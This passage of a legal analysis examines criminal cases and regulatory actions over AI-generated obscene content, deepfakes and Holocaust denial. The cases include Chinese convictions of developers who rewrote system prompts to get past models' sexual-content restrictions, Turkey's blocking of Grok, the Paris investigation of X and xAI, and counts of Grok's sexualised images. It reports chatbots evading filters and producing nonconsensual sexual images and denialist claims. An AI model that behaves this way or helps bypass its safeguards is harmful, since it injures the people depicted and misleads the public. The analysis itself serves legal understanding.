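| Police hand the case to prosecutors | Producing obscene material for profit; illegal use of information networks |
| Prosecutors indict | Disseminating obscene material for profit |
| District court convicts, September 2025 | Producing obscene material for profit |
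| Appeal court convicts, December 2026 | Producing and disseminating obscene material for profit |

The same article of China's criminal code covers producing and disseminating, with the same range of penalties, so changing the charge from one to the other need not change the punishment. But the two are hard to prove for different reasons. Dissemination suggests that material passes to other people, whereas each Alien Chat reply went only to the user who had prompted it. According to Zhang, the district court acknowledged that the content lacked the characteristics of dissemination and replaced the prosecutors' charge with producing. This avoided the question of whether private chats count as dissemination, but the court then had to explain why the defendants, rather than the users or the model, had produced the text.

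The court gave two reasons. First, under the Interim Measures, a provider of generative AI bears a producer's responsibility for generated content. Second, the defendants had "trained" the AI to output obscene content and so played the decisive role in making it. The training the court described consisted of writing instructions, not changing the model.

The regulation is a weak basis for a conviction. It assigns duties to companies so that a regulator can hold someone to them. That does not mean a provider commits the crime of production whenever its model writes something obscene. If it did, every large chatbot company in China would be at risk of prosecution each time a user got past its filters. The finding about the prompt is narrower and more convincing because it rests on something these two people chose to do.

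Zhou replied that the prompt had not caused the obscenity, because the foreign models available at the time tended to give pornographic answers anyway and users had directed the conversations that way. Some users' testimony supported him on the second point. Zhou asked the appeal court to allow experiments with the prompts. Sending the same messages to the same model with and without the disputed lines, and comparing the replies, could help settle the matter. But Zhou's claim about the models also works against Wang, because if they produced pornography without encouragement, anyone who knew this had more reason to check the chats.

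The two sides also disagreed about harm, which Zhou called an important factor in sentencing for this offence. He argued that nobody had shared the one-to-one chats publicly and asked how they had hurt the users. An analyst who spoke anonymously to the South China Morning Post answered that a model designed to generate explicit content endangers society even if the chats are private. The district court likewise found serious social harm, and stressed that the amount of material, the number of members and the proceeds far exceeded the thresholds for a crime. Those figures show that the business was large but give little indication of whether using it harmed anyone.

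Yan Erpeng, a law professor at Hainan University, objected that the developers had provided a tool and had at most helped users generate pornography. Yan thought it questionable to punish the helpers when nobody had charged the users. This would be a strong objection to a conviction for complicity, but the district court avoided it by treating the defendants as the main offenders. Its judgment therefore depends on the claim that writing the prompt made the defendants producers of the replies.

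*Calls grow to curb obscene content generated by AI* (Cao, 2026) reports that Wang Xiaohua, of East China University of Political Science and Law, said companion apps should regulate their prompt settings during development. Zhou thought the authorities should have begun with a warning or suggested corrections, especially as the defendants were a start-up that had not built the underlying model. More specific standards, which require filters and refusals, arrived only in November 2025, after the conviction. Zhou has a point about the order of events, because a regulator could have acted on the missing registration alone, without deciding who had written the chats.

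On 14 January 2026 the appeal judges adjourned the first hearing to consider whether an authoritative expert should explain how the technology works before the lawyers argued the case. An expert chosen by the court gave evidence on 21 May. Zhou told the newspaper Southern Metropolis Daily, whose report NetEase carried, that the evidence was mainly about questions such as whether large models have obvious defects. In that account of the hearing, Zhou mentioned no experiment with the prompts.

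Relatives and Zhou reported the result of the December ruling but not the reasoning, so it is unclear why the judges restored dissemination to the conviction. They may have thought that sending obscene text to thousands of users, one at a time, amounts to disseminating it, or they may have relied on the rankings and rewards that promoted popular characters. The first ground would be much broader, since almost every chatbot sends text to many people separately.

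### Convictions in Zhejiang

A court in Yuyao, in neighbouring Zhejiang province, has given a fuller argument for treating an app's makers as producers. The six defendants were led by a programmer surnamed Zheng, who had worked on AI at a large Chinese games company. According to Legal Daily's *“训练”AI模型输出淫秽图片牟利，开发者获刑* (2026), Zheng came across a foreign pornographic chatbot in July 2024 and decided to build something similar. The group rewrote system prompts to get past a base model's restrictions on sexual content and added character profiles that steered the conversation. Paying users could chat with a character and then spend points on obscene pictures.

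The service opened on a foreign platform in January 2025. Police began investigating that July and had caught all six by the end of September. By then the service had generated more than 370,000 still images and 6,000 animated ones, for which users had paid $24,000. Investigators examined a random sample of 12,500 stills and all the animations, and classed more than 9,000 of the stills and more than 5,000 of the animations as obscene. The court convicted all six of producing obscene material for profit and sentenced them to fines and prison terms of three years and one month to three years and ten months. None appealed.

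The defendants had pointed out that users chose the characters and typed the commands. The court answered that users could act only within a framework the defendants had built, and that the defendants had substantial control over what the model produced. The judge, Zhu Zhanglin, explained that producing obscene material means expressing particular ideas or feelings in it through conception, design or arrangement. By that definition, a user who describes a scene might also be a producer. But the defendants had clearly contributed too, since they had turned a model that refused such requests into a service that fulfilled them.

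Zhu was more cautious about punishment. She said courts should distinguish mass generation from generation on request, and public distribution from closed exchanges between a user and a model. They should also make some allowance for numbers that are high only because AI can produce so much so easily. That allowance is sensible, since reaching a threshold that once implied weeks of work by a pornographer may now take an afternoon.

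The defendants in another obscenity case, in the Zhejiang city of Jinhua, were users of AI tools. A former restaurant worker surnamed Chen and six others used the tools to make obscene pictures of Chinese cartoon characters, which they sold in online fan groups. They sold more than 130,000 pictures for over 160,000 yuan, according to China Newsweek's *确认了：系淫秽物品！陈某（00后）等7人获刑* (2026). Chen wrote prompts in English to get past the platform's checks. In October 2026 a court convicted all seven defendants of offences including producing obscene material, and gave them suspended sentences of eight months to two years.

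The Yuyao group had earned about the same amount but went to prison for more than three years. The outcomes may have differed partly because the Jinhua authorities counted each seller's takings separately, whereas the Yuyao defendants had worked as a team. The Jinhua sellers had also returned their profits and accepted their punishment, and they had no criminal records.

In all three cases, the court treated someone who had deliberately bypassed the safeguards as a producer. Chen did so as a user, while Wang and Zheng changed the app's instructions to bypass them for their users. If other courts follow this pattern, a company with poor filters is in less danger than one that tells its model to ignore them. Prosecutors could still argue otherwise, because the Shanghai district court relied on the Interim Measures.

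### Grok in Turkey

The Turkish case concerned insults by Grok, a chatbot developed abroad by Elon Musk's company xAI. Grok answers users publicly on X when they tag it. In early July 2025 it responded to questions in Turkish with vulgar abuse of President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, his late mother and Mustafa Kemal Atatürk, the founder of the republic. The Ankara chief public prosecutor's office opened a criminal investigation. It also asked a court to restrict access under Turkey's internet law, citing a threat to public order, and the court agreed on 9 July. Yaman Akdeniz, a Turkish law professor who monitors online censorship, counted about 50 posts that led to the decision.

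Insulting the president carries up to four years in prison in Turkey, and other provisions protect religious values and Atatürk's memory. Early press reports named no suspect at X or xAI, and it is unclear what became of the criminal inquiry.

Any prosecution would have been very difficult because Turkish law does not allow criminal penalties against companies, so the prosecutor would have needed to find a person who meant to insult Erdoğan. Probably no one at xAI saw the replies before they appeared. The company had recently instructed Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims, provided they were well substantiated. That instruction encouraged provocation, but it was very different from Alien Chat's line about explicit sexual content. A user who had goaded Grok into an insult would have been easier to charge, but that would not have affected the company.

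The blocking order required neither a suspect nor proof of intent. It was a limited remedy, because hiding old posts does not stop Grok from writing new insults when prompted.

The Chinese police could arrest the people who had written the prompts, even though both services relied on foreign technology. Alien Chat ran on foreign models, and the Yuyao service operated on a foreign platform and took payment in dollars. But the people who controlled Grok worked mainly in the United States, where the law would protect most insults to a president, and the Ankara prosecutor could expect little American help in pursuing them.

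## The Paris investigation of X and xAI, from January 2025

Prosecutors in Paris have been investigating X since January 2025. The people who run the company work in the United States, but the Paris prosecutors had an office to search and a wider choice of offences than the Ankara prosecutor, who had no suspect within reach. For the first ten months, the French case concerned X's recommendation algorithm, the software that selects which posts users see. The investigation later expanded to Grok's outputs, which still account for only part of the alleged offences.

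### From the algorithm to Grok

On 12 January 2025 the cybercrime section of the Paris prosecutor's office received two reports about X. One came from Éric Bothorel, a member of parliament from President Macron's party. *Tracking the Paris Prosecutor's Investigation into Elon Musk's X* (Hendrix, 2026) says Bothorel complained that the range of voices on X had narrowed, that nobody could tell why the algorithm had changed, and that Musk was personally intervening in the platform's management. The other report came from a cybersecurity director in the French public administration, who had noticed a major change to the algorithm followed by a surge of hateful posts.

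The prosecutors spent six months checking these claims with help from French researchers and public institutions. On 9 July they assigned the case to the national gendarmerie, and two days later they announced it. They said they suspected that the algorithm had been used for foreign interference (Parquet de Paris, 2025). But the two offences they listed came from the law on computer crime: distorting the operation of a data processing system and fraudulently extracting data from one, both as an organised group. X denied everything and called the case politically motivated.

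The investigation expanded to cover Grok in November 2025, after the chatbot posted in French that the gas chambers at Auschwitz-Birkenau were designed for "disinfection with Zyklon B against typhus", a claim long associated with Holocaust deniers. *French prosecutors summon Elon Musk over X's alleged "complicity"* (Petrequin, 2026) reports that Grok acknowledged in later posts that this was wrong and pointed to evidence that the gas had killed more than a million people there. The prosecutors added denial of crimes against humanity to the investigation.

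That month they also added complicity in possessing and distributing CSAM, and most of the evidence they have cited for it concerns X's moderation. Reuters reports that during 2025 X replaced a child-protection tool called SAFER with its own system. Between June and October, X's reports about France to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the American clearing house for such material, fell by 81.4 per cent.

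On 2 January 2026 Bothorel and another deputy, Arthur Delaporte, contacted the prosecutors because Grok had generated thousands of sexual deepfakes and posted them on X, according to itmania.hu's *Franciaország nyomozást indít az AI által lemeztelenített nők deepfake-jei ügyében*. The prosecutors added the complaint to the existing case. They allege that users could make sexualised images of minors, and of victims of the fire at the Swiss resort of Crans-Montana on New Year's Day. X announced restrictions on 14 January.

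On 3 February gendarmes searched X's Paris office, with Europol, the EU's police agency, present. According to the French law firm DDG, they were looking for data about moderation, technical information about the ranking algorithms, material on Grok, and internal documents about who made decisions. The same day, prosecutors summoned Musk and Linda Yaccarino, X's chief executive from May 2023 to July 2025, to interviews on 20 April. They also called in employees as witnesses for the week of 20 April. X called the allegations "baseless" and said the authorities had staged the search, and Musk called it a political attack. The prosecutor's office announced it would stop posting on X.

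The April interviews were voluntary, a format called *audition libre*. A person who attends one is not under arrest, can leave at any time and can stay silent, though investigators record the answers and may use them. Neither Musk nor Yaccarino attended. The prosecutors said they had "taken note of the absence of the first people summoned" and could continue without them (AFP, *Musk snubs Paris prosecutors’ summons over X, Grok*, 2026).

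On 6 May the prosecutors opened a judicial investigation, which they announced the next day. This put independent investigating judges in charge of the case. It had been a criminal case from the beginning, although Quartz (2026) describes the change as an upgrade to a criminal investigation. The prosecutors asked the judges to place three companies, Musk and Yaccarino under formal investigation (*mise en examen*), the status that a French judge gives to a suspect against whom there is serious or consistent evidence. It is not a conviction or a decision to hold a trial, and it gives the suspect's lawyers access to the file.

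The judges can summon the suspects for this purpose. If the suspects stay away, the judges can issue a warrant that has the same effect, according to Reuters' *Paris public prosecutor opens judicial investigation into Elon Musk and X* (2026). The warrant would let the judges finish their work and send absent suspects to trial.

The judges had not publicly done either by the end of August 2026. Johanna Brousse, the deputy prosecutor who heads the cybercrime section, was then about to publish a book, *Cybercombattante*. Noude reports that in it she calls for Musk to be placed under formal investigation, which her office had already asked the judges to do in May. No announcement appears to have followed in the autumn, so as far as is publicly known, nobody was under formal investigation at the start of December. French judicial investigations are confidential, so the judges may have been working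 without announcing anything. In Durov's case, judges have been at work for more than two years.

Other groups have joined the case or tried to widen it. Reporters Without Borders filed a complaint with the cybercrime section about X's policies on disinformation. The child-protection charity e-Enfance became a civil party in June, which under French law lets it consult the file and ask the judges for further inquiries. The charity is also a "trusted flagger" under the Digital Services Act, so platforms must give its reports priority. Association e-Enfance's *Pédocriminalité en ligne, contenus sexuels générés par IA* (2026) says the charity had already told the French media regulator that X had stopped using its system for detecting CSAM, left reported accounts and content online, and sometimes blocked content only in France.

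### The nine alleged offences

The Parquet de Paris (2026) statement of 7 May lists nine alleged offences but cites no articles of law. The table pairs each offence with the provision whose wording the statement follows.

| Alleged offence | Mainly about | Provision | Maximum prison term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complicity in possessing CSAM, and in distributing it as an organised group | The platform and Grok's outputs | Penal code, articles 227-23 and 121-7 | 10 years |
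| Distributing sexual deepfakes online | Grok's outputs | Penal code, article 226-8-1 | 3 years |
| Denying crimes against humanity, "facilitated" by Grok | Grok's outputs | Press law of 1881, article 24 bis | 1 year |
| Running an online platform to enable illegal transactions, as an organised group | The platform | Penal code, article 323-3-2 | 10 years |
| Distorting the operation of a data processing system, as an organised group | The algorithm | Penal code, articles 323-2 and 323-4-1 | 10 years |
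| Fraudulently extracting data from such a system, as an organised group | Data | Penal code, articles 323-3 and 323-4-1 | 10 years |
| Collecting personal data by fraudulent, unfair or unlawful means | Data | Penal code, article 226-18 | 5 years |
| Processing personal data without security measures | Data | Penal code, article 226-17 | 5 years |
| Violating the secrecy of electronic correspondence | Data | Penal code, article 226-15 | 1 year |

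Only two of the nine offences are solely about what Grok generated, and they carry relatively short maximum sentences. The long sentences are for the offences involving CSAM, the 2023 platform offence and computer crime. In French law, an "organised group" is people who have combined to prepare an offence. The label raises the penalties and often gives investigators stronger powers. It was designed for gangs, and defence lawyers will surely object that managers who run a company in the ordinary way are not a gang.

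The algorithm charge is the oldest in the case and one of those that stretch the law furthest. Article 323-2 punishes anyone who obstructs or distorts the operation of a data processing system, and the usual defendant is a hacker who attacks someone else's computers. X can argue that a company may change its own algorithm as it likes, and that a system working as its owner wants is not distorted. To overcome this defense, prosecutors would probably have to show that someone secretly manipulated the ranking, contrary to how X said it worked.

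The platform offence covers knowingly allowing illegal trade, so it fits the sale of CSAM through X accounts much better than it fits a user asking Grok for a picture. Investigators also complain that X failed to give them basic subscriber information in several cases of hate speech and antisemitism, which is similar to the complaint against Telegram but on a smaller scale.

The last three data offences in the table were new in May and were not among the seven offences that the Parquet de Paris (2026) had listed on the day of the search. The prosecutors have not said which facts these three offences are based on.

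Of the three offences in the May statement that involve Grok, the prosecutors allege *complicity* only for CSAM. Complicity presupposes that a user committed the main crime. For the sexual deepfakes and Holocaust denial, they allege the offence itself. They seem to be treating the companies and managers as accomplices of users in the first case and as publishers in the other two. The judges can reclassify the offences later, but the defences depend on the classification.

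### Child sexual abuse material

Article 227-23 punishes anyone who possesses, offers, makes available or distributes a pornographic image or "representation" of a minor. The word "representation" extends the article to drawings and generated images, so prosecutors need not show that a real child was involved. Article 121-7 defines an accomplice as someone who knowingly helped another person prepare or commit the offence.

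The prosecutors can apply these rules to X and xAI in two ways, both of which treat the user as the main offender. For files that users uploaded to X, the possible accomplice is a manager who knew about the illegal material and helped to keep it available. For images that users obtained from Grok, the possible accomplice is someone at xAI who knew that the model was producing illegal images and continued to supply the model.

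French courts normally require a positive act to convict someone as an accomplice, not merely a failure to prevent a crime. The decision to give up SAFER therefore helps the prosecutors, because it is an act that a person took. Releasing an image tool with weak filters would be another. Reuters reports that experts the prosecutors consulted think safeguards could have prevented the images.

In 2021, in a case about the cement company Lafarge's payments to Islamic State, the Cour de cassation held that an accomplice to crimes against humanity need only know what the main offenders are doing or about to do, and does not have to share their aims. If judges apply the same reasoning here, the French rule is easier to satisfy than the American one, which generally requires purpose. It is harder to satisfy than the German rule, since French law does not treat accepting a mere risk as equivalent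 to intent. A manager who knew that Grok was producing illegal images every day would be in a much worse position than one who thought it might occasionally produce one, which would be carelessness at most.

X's best defence on uploaded files is that it replaced one detection system with another and never stopped checking them. The fall of 81.4 per cent is so steep that the new system probably missed a lot, though different rules about what X reported could also partly explain it. Either way, the figure doesn't show what Musk or Yaccarino knew about the system's performance, and internal messages from the summer of 2025 would be far better evidence. X can also invoke the Digital Services Act's protection for hosts, though Wery (2026), in *Le point sur … la responsabilité de l’hébergeur*, finds that courts are becoming stricter about which platforms qualify. Godard (2026), in *La justice française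 repart à l'offensive contre Elon Musk et X*, reports an unconfirmed claim that French magistrates want to treat X as co-author of its users' offences.

xAI can blame users for the images Grok generates. Clubic's *Un utilisateur génère des contenus illégaux avec Grok, xAI l'attaque en justice* (2026) reports that xAI sued one user in July 2026, accusing him of getting around Grok's safeguards to produce illegal images. *xAI d'Elon Musk, ne pouvant plus nier que Grok génère du contenu*, an article on the French site Developpez.com, interprets the suit as an attempt to present xAI as the supplier of a neutral tool and to shift liability to users in future cases.

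This defence is convincing where a user had to defeat a filter, but not where Grok produced the images in response to a plain request. The judges can investigate how many images fall into each group. They could have an expert test the January 2026 version of Grok with the kinds of requests users sent at the time, if xAI still has that version and hands it over.

### Sexual deepfakes

Parliament added article 226-8-1 to the penal code in May 2024 and, unlike the other provisions, wrote it with generative AI in mind. It punishes anyone who shares with the public or a third party algorithm-generated sexual content that reproduces a real person's image or words without that person's consent. It also covers older kinds of montage. The maximum prison sentence is two years, or three if the content is published online. Prosecutors cited the two-year maximum in January and the three-year maximum in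 May.

The article is a strong tool against Grok's images for two reasons. First, the sexual offence has no exception for content that is labelled or obviously generated, unlike the separate French offence for non-sexual deepfakes. It is therefore no defence that everyone who saw Grok's pictures knew they were artificial. Second, the offence applies whether or not the picture was meant to humiliate the person it depicts.

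But the article punishes communicating an image, not creating it. If a user generates an image in a private session and then posts it, the user publishes it, and X and xAI are at most accomplices. When a user tags Grok on X and Grok replies in public with the image, the post comes from an account that the companies control. These public replies are the best basis for treating the companies as offenders rather than accomplices, and they distinguish this case from the earlier ones about platforms.

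Intent is again the difficulty, because the offence requires that someone at X or xAI meant to make public a sexual image of a person who had not consented, and no employee chose any of the images. Prosecutors would have to argue that managers kept Grok running when they knew it was publishing such images. Quartz describes allegations that Musk and X knew how people were using Grok.

The prosecutors publicly confirmed on 2 January that they were looking into the images, and Reuters reported a "flood" of them the next day. X did not announce its restrictions until 14 January. Whatever managers knew in December, they can hardly have been unaware of the problem during those twelve days, so the images from that period are much stronger evidence than the first ones. A court would still have to accept that knowing about a kind of image is enough when nobody knew about the particular one. The Munich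 local court accepted a similar argument against Felix Somm, though the appeal court acquitted him on other grounds. French courts have not yet ruled on the argument for a generative model.

The defence can also contest the word "sexual", because many of the images put clothed women into bikinis or underwear. eNCA's *French prosecutors suspect Musk encouraged deepfakes row to inflate X value* uses the phrase "minimal attire". A picture of someone in a bikini is not automatically sexual content, though the pose, the wording of the request and the fact that somebody undressed a stranger could make it so. This argument would probably remove some images from the case without ending it.

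### Denial of crimes against humanity

France has punished Holocaust denial since the Gayssot Act of 1990, which added article 24 bis to the press law of 1881. The article prohibits, among other things, publicly contesting the crimes against humanity that the Nuremberg tribunal judged. The Conseil constitutionnel upheld the offence in 2016. Robert Faurisson, the best-known French denier, was convicted under the act for disputing the existence of the gas chambers, and Grok's post makes a similar kind of denial. A person who posted it sincerely would almost certainly have committed the offence.

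The prosecutors' phrase "facilitated by the artificial intelligence Grok" does not correspond to any element of the law. They may have used it to avoid the hardest question in this part of the case, which is who made the statement. A model cannot be a defendant, and companies are not criminally liable for offences under the press law. Only individuals can be charged, and they must have made the statement or be legally responsible for it.

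A 1982 French law has special rules for deciding who is responsible for what is published online. The publication director is responsible if the message was fixed before it went public, as an article is when an editor approves it. Otherwise responsibility passes to the author and, if there is no author to prosecute, to the "producer", meaning the person who set up the service. Grok's replies appear without anyone's approval, so the rule on publication directors fits badly, and the author would be a piece of software. The prosecutors might therefore try to present Musk as the producer.

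The Conseil constitutionnel limited that rule in 2011, deciding that a producer cannot be guilty merely because of the content of a user's message that the producer had not seen before it went online. Otherwise, the law would create a presumption of guilt that nobody could rebut. The limit does not strictly cover Grok's post, which was not a user's message, but the reasoning still applies because Musk had no more opportunity to read the post in advance than a forum owner has.

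The strongest defence to the charge is therefore that no human is guilty, and it would be stronger still if xAI could show that it deleted the post promptly, as Grok later claimed. The prosecutors would need evidence that someone told the model to give such answers, or knew that it repeatedly gave them and let it continue. A system prompt like Alien Chat's could be such evidence, but nothing made public so far suggests that one exists. The press law adds a procedural risk, because a court can annul a request to open a judicial investigation if it does not identify the contested words precisely. The usual one-year time limit for this offence was not a problem in May.

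### Three companies and two managers

The prosecutors asked for the formal investigation of X.AI Holdings Corp, X Corp and xAI. X Corp runs the platform, xAI develops Grok, and X.AI Holdings is the parent company created when Musk merged the two in 2025. Naming all three makes sense because Grok's images passed from xAI's model to X's website. It also prevents each company from arguing that another in the group made the decision, an argument that helped Felix Somm, who ran CompuServe's German subsidiary, win his appeal. The list does not include SpaceX, Musk's rocket company. According to Il Sole 24 Ore's *Between Prosecution and Federal Juries*, SpaceX now controls xAI, which controls X, but it took over only in early 2026, after most of the events.

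A French court can convict a company only through the acts of its organs or representatives, so the prosecutors also need to investigate individuals. In February they summoned Musk and Yaccarino as the "de facto and de jure" managers of X at the time of the events. A de jure manager formally holds the office, as Yaccarino did when she was chief executive. A de facto manager makes the real decisions without holding it, and French courts look for positive acts of direction that the person performed independently. The de facto label fits Musk best during Yaccarino's tenure. Bothorel's complaint about Musk's personal interventions is relevant evidence, as are the documents about decision-making that the gendarmes looked for in X's office.

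Being a manager of either kind does not make someone guilty, because under the penal code people are criminally responsible only for their own acts. Prosecutors can use the status to answer one possible defence, that Musk merely owned the company and left others to run it. They must still connect him with particular decisions, such as replacing SAFER, loosening Grok's image filters or leaving them loose in January. Musk could reply that he had delegated moderation to people with the authority and means to handle it.

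Yaccarino has a simpler answer to much of the case, which is that she left X in July 2025. Grok's Auschwitz post became part of the investigation that November, and the wave of deepfakes began in late December. The prosecutors have little basis for pursuing her over either unless they have earlier incidents or can trace later ones to her decisions. The algorithm, the handling of users' data and the start of the change in CSAM detection more plausibly fall within her time at X. She also headed the company that ran the platform, not the one that built Grok. The May statement does not say which offences the prosecutors attribute to which person.

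Uren notes that French authorities have put personal pressure on technology executives before, most obviously in Durov's case. The threat was more effective against him because he came to France. A warrant against Musk would mainly restrict where he could travel.

### Did someone stage the deepfake scandal?

On 17 March 2026 Brousse's section sent reports to the US Justice Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets. The prosecutors suggested that someone might have deliberately created the controversy over Grok's sexual deepfakes to raise the value of X and xAI. They pointed to X's loss of momentum and to the stock market listing of the merged SpaceX and xAI, then planned for June 2026. They confirmed the referral after Le Monde reported it.

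The evidence came from public sources. The Connexion's *Elon Musk criticises French officials after they share information with US counterparts* describes posts in which Musk defended Grok's permissive approach to images and apparently shared a generated picture of Keir Starmer, the British prime minister, in a bikini. Other posts by Musk showed Grok among the most downloaded apps in some countries. Il Sole 24 Ore adds that downloads had risen sharply at the time of his posts.

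All of this could also have a much less sinister explanation, in which Grok's images caused a scandal, the scandal attracted curious users, and Musk was pleased and said so. To show that someone staged the scandal, investigators would need evidence from before it began, such as a message in which someone at xAI proposed relaxing the filters for publicity. The prosecutors described no such evidence and presented their suspicion as a possibility. It is also unclear how much a download chart influenced what investors thought the companies were worth.

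The theory is less far-fetched as an SEC matter than it may sound. In 2018 the agency investigated Musk over comments about taking Tesla private, which had raised its share price, and reached a settlement with him. French prosecutors have an obvious reason not to pursue the matter themselves, since the companies and most of their investors are American.

X's French lawyer was not immediately available when AFP asked about the referral. Musk replied on X by insulting the officials' intelligence in French, without addressing the substance. In February, X had "categorically" denied any wrongdoing in the wider investigation. There is no public sign that either American body has acted on the reports, and in April the Justice Department refused to help with the French case.

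The suspicion could still matter in Paris because, if true, it would be strong evidence of intent. Managers who had encouraged the images to attract attention could not claim that the model had surprised them. The suspicion's usefulness to prosecutors is also a reason for caution about the referral. Their case over the deepfakes is weakest on what managers knew and wanted, and they have very little evidence for the theory that would fill that gap.

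### Compliance as the aim of a prosecution

When prosecutors announced the search in February, they said they were taking a "constructive" approach, ultimately to ensure that X complied with French law. The April interviews were meant to give Musk and Yaccarino a chance to present their position and any measures they planned. The May statement put more weight on enforcing the law and protecting victims, but repeated that platforms had to be brought into compliance.

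This is an unusual way to describe a criminal case. Prosecutors normally ask whether someone committed an offence, while regulators order a company to change what it does. An offer to discuss improvements is also odd when the alleged offences include organised distribution of CSAM. If the prosecutors believe that managers knowingly helped with that, better filters would not be an adequate response. If they don't, they seem to be using offences punishable by ten years in prison to get the company's attention. The US Justice Department made roughly this objection when it refused to help.

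On a more sympathetic reading, French prosecutors may reasonably prefer changing X to closing it, because it is a mostly lawful service with a large French audience. They have treated other services differently. The chat site Coco closed in 2024, and its manager is accused of complicity in spreading CSAM, among other offences. Telegram began to cooperate more with the authorities after Durov's arrest. That experience may well have persuaded Brousse's section that a criminal investigation can change a company before any court rules.

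During the preliminary stage, the prosecutors could reward improvement, because French prosecutors decide whether to pursue an offence and may drop a minor case if the offender puts things right. They can also offer companies a formal settlement, which can include a supervised compliance programme, but the legislature reserved it mainly for corruption, tax fraud and environmental offences.

The prosecutors gave up most of this flexibility when they opened the judicial investigation. They can no longer withdraw the case, and only the judges can close it or send it to trial. Even if X completely reformed its moderation, the judges would still have to decide whether there was enough evidence of what its managers did in 2025 and January 2026.

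Once a company is under formal investigation, the judges can try to change its behaviour by requiring a financial guarantee, forbidding certain activities connected with the alleged offence, or putting the company under the supervision of a court-appointed agent. They would find it hard to enforce these measures against companies based in the United States.

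## Prosecutors or regulators: how states answered the Grok images of January 2026

The Paris prosecutors already had a case open against X when its users began asking Grok to undress strangers in photos. Most other authorities had no such case and left the matter to regulators or civil courts. The images reached all these countries at about the same time, so the differences in response probably reflect the legal systems more than the images.

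### How many images Grok posted

Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) report in *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* that Grok's account on X posted more than 4.4 million images between 31 December 2025 and 8 January 2026, about fourteen times as many as in the previous nine days. For the New York Times, they used one AI model to find women in 525,000 images from the first week of January and another to judge whether the images were sexual, then checked a selection by hand. They estimated that at least 41 per cent of the posts, or 1.8 million, were sexualised images of women.

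The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated the total number of sexualised images at three million. It took a random sample of 20,000 images posted from 29 December to 8 January and used an AI-assisted analysis, which classed 12,995 of them as sexualised. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* shows how the group applied that proportion to 4.6 million images. The group's total is higher partly because it included men and children and covered two more days.

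The group's sample contained 101 sexualised images of children, from which it estimated 23,000 on X. With so few images, sampling error alone means the true number could be anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000. In *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, Vergnolle (2026) reports at least 23,000 CSAM images. The data don't support that claim, because the true number could be lower and because the group counted any picture of someone in underwear or swimwear as sexual. Not every such picture of a child is illegal.

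*Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026), a study for the non-profit AI Forensics, used a Google model to describe 20,000 images collected from 25 December to 1 January, mostly before the peak. Of these, 53 per cent showed people in minimal attire, and 2 per cent showed someone who looked 18 or younger. Bouchaud checked that 2 per cent by hand and found 30 pictures of girls or young women in minimal attire, a rate less than a third of that in the campaign group's sample.

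Other counts covered shorter periods. According to TechSpot, the researcher Genevieve Oh followed the account for 24 hours in early January and classed 85 per cent of its images as sexualised. *Undressed Images Spur Regulators* cites Oh's rate of up to 6,700 an hour, which is of the same order of magnitude as the New York Times estimate. Indicator reports that Copyleaks, which makes AI-detection software, saw roughly one nonconsensual sexualised image a minute on 31 December in the stream it was watching.

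The larger counts did not measure consent, so they include any adult who asked for a bikini picture of themselves. Bouchaud's data suggest that such requests were a minority. Nearly all mentions of Grok were in replies, and 97.5 per cent of those replies were to someone else's post.

Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026), in *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit*, tried to count only nonconsensual images, but their sample ran from February to late March, after X had introduced restrictions. From two million public conversations with Grok, they examined about 50,000 in which it had made an image. An AI model flagged 2,643 of these, and about 1,500, or 3 per cent of the 50,000, remained after human annotation. That drop is a reason for caution about the January totals, which also relied on AI models. Nearly a quarter of the people targeted were private individuals.

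These figures also leave out Grok's app and website, where users could get far more explicit pictures than on X, according to AI Forensics' *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026). One illegal image is enough for an offence, so to a prosecutor the totals matter mainly as evidence of what managers knew.

### Regulators and blocking orders

The main regulatory and civil responses were:

| Authority | Formal step | Position in early December 2026 |
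|---|---|---|
| Indonesia | Blocked Grok, 10 January | Restored access on conditions, 1 February |
| Malaysia | Blocked Grok, 11 January | Restored access, 23 January |
| Ofcom, the UK's online safety regulator | Opened an investigation of X, 12 January | Deciding whether X broke the law |
| California's attorney general | Sent xAI a cease-and-desist letter, 16 January | Had not sued by late November |
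| European Commission | Opened proceedings against X, 26 January | No decision |
| Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data regulator | Opened investigations of X and xAI, 3 February | No decision announced |
| Data Protection Commission, Ireland's data regulator | Announced an inquiry into X, 17 February | No decision announced |
| Virginia and Oregon | Sued SpaceX and X Corp, 23 November | Pending |

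Only Indonesia and Malaysia stopped any of the images while the problem was at its height, which they did by blocking Grok. Like the court in Ankara, they could do this without a suspect or proof of intent. But the blocks also cut off every lawful use of Grok, which is one reason they could not last long.

The European Commission must show that X broke its duties under the Digital Services Act, which requires the largest platforms to identify and reduce the risks their services create. Vergnolle found that none of the three annual risk reports X had published assessed Grok. In one, X classed the spread of CSAM as a "low risk item". The Commission must therefore decide whether Grok is part of X's service or a system related to it. Vergnolle argues that it is one or the other, which seems right because the Grok account answers users publicly on the platform. The American government is also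 pressing the Commission to enforce the act less strictly.

Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) examines whether X met several duties under the Online Safety Act, including the duty to properly assess the risk of illegal content. Under the act, a generated image that someone shares on X counts as user content, just as a photograph does. But the law firm Katten explains that a chatbot is outside the act if people can interact only with the chatbot itself, it does not search multiple websites or databases, and it cannot generate pornography.

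In October Ofcom began deciding whether X had complied. It dropped one part of the case after X changed its systems to keep pornography from children and from users who had not verified their age, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026). If Ofcom finds a breach, it must issue a provisional decision and hear X's response before making a final one.

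Ofcom can ask a court to order a service blocked, but it needs much the same evidence for a temporary order as for a full one. In *Online Safety Act*, a letter to a House of Lords committee, Griffiths (2026) admits that this process does not allow "particularly speedy action". Griffiths, who heads Ofcom's online safety work, suggests a new power to order interim measures in urgent cases.

Data regulators can pursue the company more easily because data protection law applies as soon as the system processes someone's photograph. They do not need to prove that anyone published the result or that it was sexual. A photograph of an identifiable person is personal data, and so is a version in which software has removed the person's clothes. The British regulator is examining whether X and xAI processed such data lawfully (ICO, 2026). Ireland's Data Protection Commission (2026) has opened a similar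 inquiry into the creation and publication of the images.

### The Virginia and Oregon suits

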